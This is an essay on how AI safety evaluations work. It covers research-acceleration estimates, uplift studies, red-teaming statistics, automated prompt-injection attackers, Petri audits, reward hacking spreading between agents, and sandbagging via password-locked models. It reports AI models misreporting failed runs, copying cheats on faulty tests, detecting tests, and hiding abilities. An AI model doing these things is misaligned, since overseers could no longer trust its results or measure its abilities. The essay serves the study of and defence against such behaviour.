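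The missing 35% may be the hardest part. The models were good at suggesting promising research directions, which is a senior person's job in most organisations, but worse at turning them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on answer length, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A human researcher with good ideas could make the same mistake, but a supervisor would expect them to notice that nearly a quarter of the data was missing.

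When Epoch repeated the test with newer models, none met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index (Kelly Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). A high score on a general scale of ability therefore doesn't show that a model can do a whole job at Epoch, even when it scores far above earlier models.

Epoch's test is biased in the other direction. Epoch's staff removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and they now partly automate that step in their daily work. If they remove every task that a model learns to do, models will always fail the remaining tasks, however much of the original job AI has taken over. An evaluator who waited for a model to pass this kind of test could miss a great deal of automation.

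### Faster progress before anyone is replaced

AI can affect safety by speeding up research, even if it doesn't replace a single researcher. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In May, METR (2026) objected that this argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, which could also be dangerous. METR also found the supporting evidence weak. Some of it came from a survey of how people used the model, which had a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

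Anthropic's policy from July covers both possibilities. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research staff at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. "Dramatic acceleration" also crosses the threshold, whether or not AI can fill anyone's job. AI capabilities must improve twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the increase, and the trend must look likely to lead to further acceleration.

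Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, developers ordinarily triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9 = 81 times. Making each researcher twice as productive might have a much smaller effect, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power for experiments.

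This alternative avoids the premise that danger starts when AI can fill a role. In March 2025 Anthropic had also set a threshold at the full automation of entry-level AI research work. That threshold assumed that AI would master junior work before senior work, as people do in their careers. A model that proposes good research directions but botches the set-up of a pilot experiment doesn't follow that order.

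METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the clearest evidence that acceleration can come before replacement. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. If Anthropic's threshold had mentioned only replacement, doubling the rate of progress would not have met it.

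The estimate is uncertain. Using Anthropic's private capability index, METR estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, other causes alone would have made progress about 1.2 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of those causes.

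With numbers like these, nobody can be sure whether the rate has passed 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic handled the question in August. Publicly, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version of the report, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR staff agree with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but think they may already have crossed the early warning threshold.

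### What it costs to measure the effect directly

METR could measure the acceleration only because Anthropic gave it access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

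According to Mowshowitz, recent unreleased internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. He thinks that with public models alone, one could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. An outsider trying to enforce the acceleration threshold without access to the internal models would therefore have had weaker evidence of a change.

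As a condition of access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report, which is why so much of the key evidence is missing. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether its conclusions depended on it. Readers can then see how much they must take on trust, but they still can't check the conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a safety reason as well as a commercial one, because publishing such information could speed up the race between developers.

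The process showed how much an outside assessor depends on the company. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. This would avoid both problems but requires a government willing to do it.

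Delay is also a problem. METR published its view of the models of 15 July on 5 November, 113 days later. Time horizons double in almost exactly that time at the rate Faisal reported, about 3.6 months per doubling. An early warning that arrives one doubling late may still be useful to historians and legislators, but it can't guide a decision about whether to train the next model.

### Comparing people who use different models

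An uplift experiment can be faster and needs less access, because outsiders can run it on any model they can use. The natural design is to give some people AI and others none, then compare their work. METR ran this kind of experiment with experienced open-source developers in early 2025 and found that AI tools made them about 20% slower.

When METR repeated the experiment from August 2025, the design no longer gave reliable results. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who refused were probably the ones who benefited most, so the remaining sample would make AI look less useful than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered. Some participants now ran several agents at once, so METR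 could no longer reliably measure how long each task took them.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the first problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. All participants had eight hours of their own working time to make the same model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

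This design measures the combined work of a person and a model, so it doesn't matter which of them supplies which skill. It counts whatever a model with a strange mixture of abilities adds, which would be hard to do by comparing the model with a mid-career engineer. But a speed-up of 1.8 on one task with an easily measured result may not apply to the rest of AI research. The figure can also overstate the improvement, as TasteVal's multiplier can, if people with Opus 4.6 made little progress in their last hours.

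The pilot also can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. One could compare each model with the one before it, but the comparisons would need to go back to people without AI, and errors would build up with each one. Anthropic's biology threshold has the same difficulty, since it compares present models with those of 2023.

Uplift studies are cheaper to run for ordinary programming than for dangerous fields. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a set of 50 tasks that each take a person with AI about an hour, at an estimated cost of around $10,000 for every new model. The post also suggests having two or three engineers do each task, which would raise the cost to $20,000 or $30,000. Experts in AI research or cybersecurity might cost ten times as much. These sums are small for a company that trains leading models but large for an academic group that wants to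 test each new one. The proposal also saves money by estimating, rather than measuring, how long the tasks would take without AI, so its uplift figures would be only as accurate as those estimates.

### Choosing the people for a baseline

Any threshold that mentions a novice or an expert needs a human baseline, and the result depends on which people provide it. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models and found that the methods and documentation were often too poor to support claims that a model was better than people. The paper includes a checklist based on what social scientists have long required of surveys and tests.

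Much of their advice concerns decisions made before anyone takes the test. Researchers should define the population of interest, recruit a representative sample, and make it large enough to detect the difference they care about. People and models should get the same questions under conditions as comparable as possible. When researchers publish the result, they should include its statistical uncertainty and enough detail about the participants for others to judge it.

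The wording of a safety threshold specifies the population of interest. If OpenAI's threshold is about people with a basic technical background, even a careful comparison with professors of virology doesn't test whether a model meets it. The virologists' average score of 22.1% is good evidence that the exam is hard, but it can't show how many novices a model would help, even with a larger sample of virologists.

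Test conditions for people and models can never be fully equal, because people get tired and models can easily be run many times. Researchers shouldn't always try to equalise them anyway. They need to remove differences in time, tools and instructions when studying whether a model has the same underlying ability as a person. But when estimating danger, they should give each side what it would have in real life, since a terrorist using a model would not be bound by an exam's time limit. The STREAM standard has developers report how the human test differed from the AI's, which at least lets readers see which comparison was made.

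A good baseline also goes out of date because the tools people use keep changing. A score from 2025 may not describe what a novice can do in 2027 with an ordinary search engine that contains an AI. Researchers who want to know how people perform without AI have to measure it while they can still find people willing to work that way. They were already having trouble finding such people in 2025 at the rates METR paid.

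## Red-team testing guided by what people think to try

Baselines and capability thresholds concern abilities that someone has already named, so developers use red teaming to look for failures that nobody has thought of yet. Any failure counts as a finding, however the system works inside. But if testers find nothing and conclude that the system is safe, they are making a humanlike assumption, that the inputs that break an AI are ones people would think to try.

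### What a clean result proves

A red-team exercise tests a sample of possible inputs. Suppose testers try 3,000 inputs and the model handles them all properly. If the model fails on a share p of such inputs, the chance of 3,000 clean tests is (1 − p)^3000. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than that.

The bound holds only for inputs drawn the way the testers drew theirs. Suppose the model always fails on one kind of input, which makes up 0.01% of what people try and 2% of what the deployed system meets. It might be a message from another AI agent, or a request in a language that hardly any tester speaks. The chance that all 3,000 tests miss it is

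(1 − 0.0001)^3000 ≈ 0.74

So about 74% of the time, the tests miss a problem that makes the deployed system fail on at least one in 50 inputs. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the testers would need about 30,000 inputs of their own, or about 150 drawn at random from real use.

More generally, if each kind of input is at most w times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most w times the rate in testing. Here w is 200, so the bound of 0.1% in testing becomes 20% in use. If the testers never try some kind of input that occurs in use, w is infinite and their clean tests give no bound. The calculation also treats the tests as independent, but 3,000 rewordings of 30 ideas are not independent, and they give much weaker evidence than tests of 3,000 separate ideas.

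When the danger is a human attacker, what people think to try is the right thing to sample, provided that the testers think of the same things as the attackers, which depends on who the testers are. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, put 75 harmful requests from a standard benchmark to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, which by the same arithmetic puts its failure rate in English below about 4%. Gaikwad then used machine translations of the same requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and got 35 unsafe answers out of 375, or 9.3%. Poor translation or mistakes by the model that labelled the answers may explain some of the difference, but a team that tested only in English would have seen no sign of a problem.

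### People against programs

Programs can try far more inputs than people can. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compares manual and automated attacks on Crucible, a public site where anyone can practise attacking protected language models. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, from February 2024 to March 2025. Each user's work on each challenge counts as one case. Users eventually succeeded in 47.6% of the cases they worked on by hand, 69.5% of those where they automated at least some of the work, and 76.9% of those where they automated all of it.

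This comparison heavily favored automation. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual sessions. Users also chose their own method, and those who write a program for a challenge are probably more skilled and determined than those who type a few messages and leave, who count as manual failures.

People had a higher success rate than automation on five of the 30 challenges. Mulla and colleagues link this advantage to creative reasoning and to challenges that depend on complicated context. The evidence is thin because so few users automated those challenges. On one of them, people succeeded 41% of the time and automation 25%, but the 25% represents about one success in four cases. Successful human attempts took a median of 1.5 minutes, against 11.6 for automation, but hardly anyone would write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in two minutes. The division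 between creative and systematic work also isn't clear-cut, since people were 6.7 times as fast on one challenge that called for systematic searching.

In many of these cases a person presumably still chose the line of attack, and the program tried hundreds of variations on it. More recent systems choose the attack themselves. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained mainly to find prompt injections. These are instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to turn the agent against its user. The attacking model earns a reward when an attack works, and the models it attacks earn one when they resist and finish their original task, so both sides keep improving. On scenarios from a 2025 competition, GPT-Red succeeded far more often than the human competitors had.

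Wallace and colleagues note in a footnote that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. OpenAI's researchers chose which harmful goals GPT-Red would pursue in training and which parts of the material it could alter. Within those limits, it searches much better than people do.

### Searching for variety

Rewarding a program for success can also narrow its search. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one open model to attack another and rewarded it only when an attack worked. Tava measured variety by converting each attempt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then averaging the distances between attempts with the same goal. By the end of training, this average had fallen to between 61% and 63% of its starting value in all three runs, while the success rate had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. Tava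 decided when to stop after looking at interim results, so the exact figures are less certain than they seem. But Wallace and colleagues also found in early experiments that an attacker trained against a single opponent often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Many successful attacks may therefore exploit the same weakness.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, required variety instead of hoping for it. Their program looks for the most serious set of failures it can find, subject to two conditions: the prompts must differ enough from one another, and the failures must cover most of six categories, such as leaking data or deliberately underperforming. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. With the same number of queries, the program found 47 confirmed failures and three human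 experts found 12. Removing parts of the method had these effects:

| Version of the search | Failures found | Categories covered | New kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 47 | 6 of 6 | 12 |
| No diversity condition | 39 | 4 of 6 | 6 |
| No coverage condition | 44 | 2 of 6 | 10 |
| No collected starting prompts | 28 | 4 of 6 | 6 |

Without the coverage condition, the program found almost as many failures but in only a third of the categories, so the number of failures is a poor measure of how widely a program has searched. The search also relied on people, since its starting prompts came from vulnerability databases and research papers. Without those prompts, the program found 19 fewer failures, as the last row shows.

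People also decided what would count as a failure. One part of the scoring looks for key words, and another compares each answer with known examples. A failure unlike any of those examples would score low on both, so the search would probably move away from it. Only the third part, which measures oddities such as abnormal length or inconsistency, might detect it.

Full coverage therefore means only that the tests cover a list somebody wrote. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) states this limit for its own search, which fills a grid of five kinds of edit at five strengths. A full grid covers only those 25 combinations, a tiny part of what could go wrong in ordinary language. Gaikwad proposes measuring separately how thoroughly testers search a given list of harms and how quickly they add new kinds of harm to it. Automation is the right tool for searching the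 list. For adding to it, Gaikwad wants testers who live and work in different circumstances from the developers.

Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, also argue for keeping human experts, citing evidence from content moderation. Social media companies automated moderation to handle more posts at lower cost. The automated systems then removed pictures of women breastfeeding and missed hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar, mistakes that someone who knew the context could have avoided. Zhang and colleagues propose that programs generate variations on prompts written by experts, and that the experts keep enough control over the work to build skill.

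This is an argument by analogy and doesn't show that human testers find more failures. It is most convincing for harms that depend on local knowledge. A more varied group of testers still tries only what someone in it would think of, and none of them is likely to type the near-gibberish strings that researchers found by computer search.

### Automated auditors with human scenarios

Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses language models to do most of a tester's work. A researcher writes a seed, a short description of a situation to test. A model called the auditor then acts out the situation, playing the users and inventing the tools and documents that the target model sees. Each conversation runs for up to 30 turns, according to *Inspect Petri*, the guide from Meridian Labs, the non-profit that now develops the tool. A third model scores the transcript for behaviours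 such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

The ideas still come mostly from people. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which increased the number of seeds from 111 to 181, explains that writing them is mostly brainstorming. The writers draw on real incidents, earlier safety research and conversations with colleagues. They then try the drafts on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily, and drop drafts that seem unlikely to produce anything informative. This screening saves money but also favours seeds that bring out the failures earlier models had.

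Anthropic warns that Petri's absolute scores mean little, because they depend on how many of the seeds could bring out a given behaviour, which is "largely arbitrary". Each score is a failure rate on a mixture of situations that no deployed system will meet. The scores can still be used to compare models tested on the same seeds.

The auditor improvises, so it reaches situations that the seed's writer never imagined. But it learned from human writing how a dishonest manager or a desperate customer behaves. Having a model write the seeds too wouldn't remove that influence.

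Varying a scenario one detail at a time depends less on intuition. In one set of Petri tests, the target model worked as an agent inside a fictional company and came across evidence of wrongdoing, which some models tried to report to outsiders. The researchers then varied the details, including how bad the wrongdoing was. Models sometimes still tried to report the company for putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean, which a person would see no reason to report. Anthropic suspects the models were following the pattern of a familiar story. The researchers didn't need to predict this failure to find it, because the harmless version was one more variation to run.

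### Cheating that spreads between agents

A test in which one person questions one model can't show what happens when models work together, however many inputs it covers. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents to see whether they learn to cheat from one another. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

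In team experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' work. These results are all for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| The record holds only honest work | 4% |
| The record holds a cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| The record holds a cheat that an AI reviewer has almost always rejected | 34% |
| Network of 256 agents, no neighbour has cheated | 2% |
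| Network of 256 agents, at least one neighbour has cheated | 44% |

A tester who gave this model 3,000 problems to solve alone would have a precise estimate of how often it cheats in that setting, but would not discover the 94% figure. In the earlier calculation, w is infinite for an agent that has just seen a teammate's cheat succeed.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but in teams that began with an empty record, 33% of agents still cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. The technology site tbreak describes a case at Google DeepMind in which nobody planted a cheat. One of 100 agents working on mathematical conjectures found a flaw in the program that checked proofs, and fake solutions spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Other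 agents audited the fakes and complained. Anderson concludes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safe behaviour in single agents often fails to carry over to groups.

Vaid got the idea from research showing that people are more likely to break a rule after seeing others break it with approval. The human analogy helped find a failure that the usual tests would have missed, but it was a less reliable guide to why the agents copied. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Approval therefore mattered, but most agents copied even without it. Vaid's other explanation is that the record gave agents a method that worked when every honest solution had failed.

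In another experiment, agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. If Vaid had relied on human-written examples, the effect would have looked far weaker.

The results cover only programming problems with a single faulty test, and one of the six main models, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, but a new agent working from the first one's notes cheated hardly more often than usual. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

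### What a wider search costs

A wider search produces more situations that would never happen, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked which was real. The judge picked the audit only 4.6% of the time; 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised this to 32.8%. These resources helped much less when the situation was strange. For a scenario in which the model could prevent its own shutdown, the figure stayed near zero until the researchers rewrote the seed, which raised it to only 19.3%.

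Filtering out implausible material may also remove what testers are looking for. Petri has a filter that makes the auditor rewrite unrealistic moves. When Anthropic combined it with more realistic seeds, some models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because they no longer noticed the opportunity. Kissane and colleagues found that their judge rated real conversations with harmful requests as less realistic than everyday ones. A filter with the same bias would throw out rare situations that do occur. For prompt injection, Wallace and colleagues use a check that relies less on what seems normal. They verify that the attacker changed only material a real attacker could have changed.

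Somebody also has to judge the results. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. Anthropic's automated audit produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds, but its summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. A researcher who spent up to two hours reading the most suspicious transcripts identified all five models correctly. The scoring model had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but the averages hid it because even the harmless models often misbehaved in other ways. One of the most useful scores for finding the sabotage measured "unprompted bizarre behavior", a category that doesn't require anyone to say in advance what the failure will look like.

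A red team may have nobody who can judge a finding. Gaikwad reports a 24% failure rate in Yoruba for one type of request, based on six answers that no Yoruba speaker has checked. When the input is near-gibberish, no speaker of any language could help. A developer can block one string that works, but without knowing why it works, they can't tell how many others would work.

Testers can measure whether a repair works on attacks that the model hasn't seen, even if nobody understands the original failure. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on some of GPT-Red's attacks and kept other attacks, and whole kinds of task, out of the training. GPT-5.6 then resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 competition, but its success rate at resisting attacks in the withheld sets ranged from just over 50% to 89%. A developer who had only the human-written attacks would have reported a perfect score, although those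 attacks were old and people attacking GPT-5.6 afresh might have done better. Finding GPT-Red's attacks took a training run about as large as the one OpenAI uses to turn a recent GPT-5 model into a finished product, which few other organisations could afford.

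## Models trained to hide an ability: prompting against fine-tuning

Red-teaming and most tests of dangerous abilities involve prompting a model and reading its output. They rely on the assumption that a model able to do a task will do it when asked clearly, as a cooperative expert would.

After training, a language model can have an ability that it doesn't show on request, because training changes which answers it gives to which prompts but may leave intact whatever in the network could produce better ones. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) notes that many techniques meant to remove dangerous knowledge only hide it, and that people can often recover it with an unusual prompt. Abilities can also be hidden by accident, as when some earlier models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

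When a model conceals what it can do, researchers call it sandbagging. The word suggests a motive, but training alone can produce the behaviour.

### An ability that appears only with a password

When a model fails a test, nobody can normally tell whether the ability is missing or hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building models whose ability they already knew.

They distinguish exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself, would make the model exhibit it. For translating French words, "answer as a professional translator" is reasonable, but pasting in a French dictionary isn't. The ability is hidden from an evaluator who doesn't know a prompt that works.

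Greenblatt and colleagues trained open models of about seven billion parameters to give good answers when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The usual password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The score with the password shows how much ability the model has, and the score without it is what an ordinary test would find. The researchers then tried to recover the difference without using the password. The result is easiest to read as a share:

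share recovered = (score after − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 20% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after the evaluator's efforts, the evaluator has recovered three quarters of the hidden ability.

The main method was fine-tuning, which means training the model further, here on worked examples of the task. It needed remarkably few of them:

| Task | Good demonstrations needed | Final score |
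|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | Often one, for most of the ability | Close to the score with the password |
| Solving mathematics problems | Often one, for most of the ability | Close to the score with the password |
| Explaining what is wrong with a program | A few | Well below it |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | A few hundred | Close to it |

In a commentary on the experiment, Roger and Greenblatt suggest that the exam questions needed more examples because a single letter carries little information. Demonstrations from one subject also recovered ability in others, even when each subject had its own password.

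Fine-tuning fell short on the program critiques because the model had trouble imitating GPT-4's reference critiques. When Greenblatt and colleagues instead used critiques from the model they had trained to do this task well, the locked model came very close to its full score. So a demonstration has to be correct and show a way of working that the model can follow. When people write the demonstrations, fine-tuning can therefore contain its own humanlike assumption. Roger and Greenblatt warn that some abilities may depend on forms of reasoning that people don't understand.

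Fine-tuning also fell short when the demonstrations were poor. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than that model but stayed below their full ability however many examples they got. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this result weakens a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic looked for dangerous abilities in Claude 3 by training it on answers from an earlier Claude.

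The experiments also included reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, only a way to recognise a correct answer. In one version, the model produced 640 answers, trained on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the ability when the locked model sometimes answered correctly. On mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a very bad mathematician, there were hardly any correct answers to reward, and the method did much worse.

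Training on the weak model's own bad answers slightly improved the scores on two of the four tasks. A student who copies out wrong answers doesn't usually get better at the subject. Greenblatt and colleagues treat the effect as spurious and too small to explain their main results, but it is a reminder that a model can respond to training quite differently from a person.

### Prompting under the same test

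The 2024 experiment couldn't show whether clever prompting would have done as well as fine-tuning, because Greenblatt and colleagues had made no special effort to make their models resist prompting. Later studies compared the two. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study by Hofstätter and colleagues, found that prompting could recover some hidden abilities but that only fine-tuning worked on programming tasks, according to the summary by Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*.

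Prompting did much worse when someone tried to defeat it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest organised by the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse than they could unless the input contained a trigger. The other team had 160 person-hours to find those two by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. The prompts included worked examples and sixteen sets of standing instructions, some of them just Bible verses. The team reasoned that if an irrelevant prompt raised a model's score, the model had probably been holding back.

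The testers correctly classified one of five models. Irrelevant prompts often helped the honest models at least as much as the locked ones. The testers' report named Cedar, one of the two locked models, as the only model fit to deploy. They were 95% sure that a model called Yew was sandbagging. Yew was a copy of the small model they used as their trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. The added layers made it look like a bigger model, so they expected it to perform better.

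In the next round, the testers had 80 person-hours and could fine-tune. They trained Cedar repeatedly on one correct solution written by a stronger model. On each task they tried, Cedar then scored higher than it had with its password. The other locked model, Oak, underperformed only on hacking puzzles. The team ran out of time before trying those, but the researchers later found that training on one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

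Even so, the testers ended up judging only two of the five models correctly, partly because fine-tuning improved some honest models too. That is a serious weakness in a method for catching sandbaggers, but it matters less in a capability test, where the evaluator wants to know what the model can do, not why it did badly before.

Training on a different task was unreliable. A demonstration from a set of science questions improved Cedar's hacking by 17 points, because Cedar held back on nearly everything, but the same approach did not help Oak. An evaluator worried about a particular ability therefore needs demonstrations of that ability or a very similar one.

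Training the models to stop refusing requests didn't help at all, and most scores fell. This is a problem because developers often test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which answers harmful requests that the released version would refuse. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains that this is convenient because one such model can be used for many different tests. But a model that always answers may still give bad answers to questions it could get right. Developers who treat willingness to answer as proof of full effort are relying on the cooperative-expert premise again.

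### When the evaluator's examples are weak

The testers in that contest could copy from a stronger model. Someone evaluating the most capable model in the world can't. Ryd and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, looked at what an evaluator can do with worse teachers. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers, then tried to recover its ability in olympiad mathematics, science and competitive programming. The teachers were GPT-4o-mini and the much weaker Llama 3.1-8B. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* gives these figures:

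| Method | Share of full performance |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85–94% |
| Fine-tuning on Llama 3.1-8B's answers | 40% on mathematics |
| Fine-tuning on ten answers known to be correct | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Almost no real gain |
| Fine-tuning on a weak teacher's answers, then reinforcement learning | 88–99% |

Reinforcement learning alone failed because the model learned to write convincing wrong answers that its weak teacher accepted. Fine-tuning the model first got it to attempt correct answers, which reinforcement learning could then strengthen. This is a clear advance on 2024, when a very weak starting point was enough to make reinforcement learning fail.

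However, when Ryd and colleagues let the model recognise whether it was in training or in use, the combined method's result with the weakest teacher fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science. A model that can tell the difference can answer well during training and go back to its old behaviour afterwards, so an evaluator needs to make the two situations look the same.

### Recovering ability without training

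Le and colleagues found a way to bring out hidden abilities without changing the weights, the numbers that training sets. As a model works, its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers, h. Le and colleagues recorded this activity when a model answered honestly and when it held back, and used the average difference to define a direction, v. During the test they set the activity along that direction to its honest value, t*, and left everything else alone:

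h → h − (h·v)v + t*v

On eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden ability, as much as fine-tuning did. Two to five pairs of recordings were enough to find the direction.

*The Elicitation Game* reported that changing a model's activity doesn't recover a hidden ability, but it tested only nudges in the right direction. Le and colleagues found why nudging fails. In a model they studied closely, accuracy stayed at the locked level until they had moved the activity about 61% of the way to its honest value, and then it jumped. An evaluator who went only halfway would see no improvement and might conclude that the model had no hidden ability. This would be an easy mistake to make, because people who are holding back usually give something away under partial pressure.

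The main difficulty is getting the honest recordings. For the password-locked models, Le and colleagues made them by supplying the password, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. They say a few honest examples could work instead. The recordings needn't involve anything dangerous, since a direction found with school science questions also recovered hidden knowledge relevant to weapons. But the right direction depends on how the model was trained to hold back. The method recovered only 44% on one of the models from *The Elicitation Game*, and it failed on models with a different kind of protection, called circuit-breaking. Fine-tuning is still the most widely adopted approach, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026).

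### Revealing an ability or teaching one

Fine-tuning doesn't require the model to respond to a request as a person would, but if a model does well after training, the training may have taught it the task rather than revealed an ability it already had.

The sandbagging contest included a plain case of this, a test of noughts and crosses against a program that always replied in the same way. After training on one successful game, most of the models, honest or locked, scored close to 100% because they could repeat the moves. Oak's hacking score is harder to interpret. The single demonstration raised it by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13. The other 22 points can't have come from removing the lock. Perhaps Oak learned from the demonstration how to use the tools.

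A control model helps to separate what the fine-tuning taught from what the suspect model could already do. The control should resemble the suspect model as closely as possible but lack the ability. The evaluator gives both models the same fine-tuning and compares the gains. Suppose the suspect model rises from 30% to 70% and the control from 30% to 40%. About 10 points of the suspect model's gain came from things the training can teach any such model, including the expected answer format. The other 30 points are evidence that it already had the ability.

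Good controls exist for some small models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) provides matched models of 6.9 billion parameters, some trained on ordinary text and others on text with hazardous biology filtered out. *DETER* (2026) measures how much fine-tuning a model needs to match an unfiltered one when its developers have suppressed a subject during its original training. That is how much fine-tuning it takes to teach the subject, so if a suspect model reaches the same level with a tiny fraction of that amount, it probably had the knowledge already.

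For the largest models, a proper control would mean repeating most of the original training, which hardly anyone could afford. Evaluators can use a smaller model instead, as the contest's testers did, but stronger models generally learn more from each example. The suspect model would then gain more partly because it learns faster, and the evaluator would overestimate what it had been hiding.

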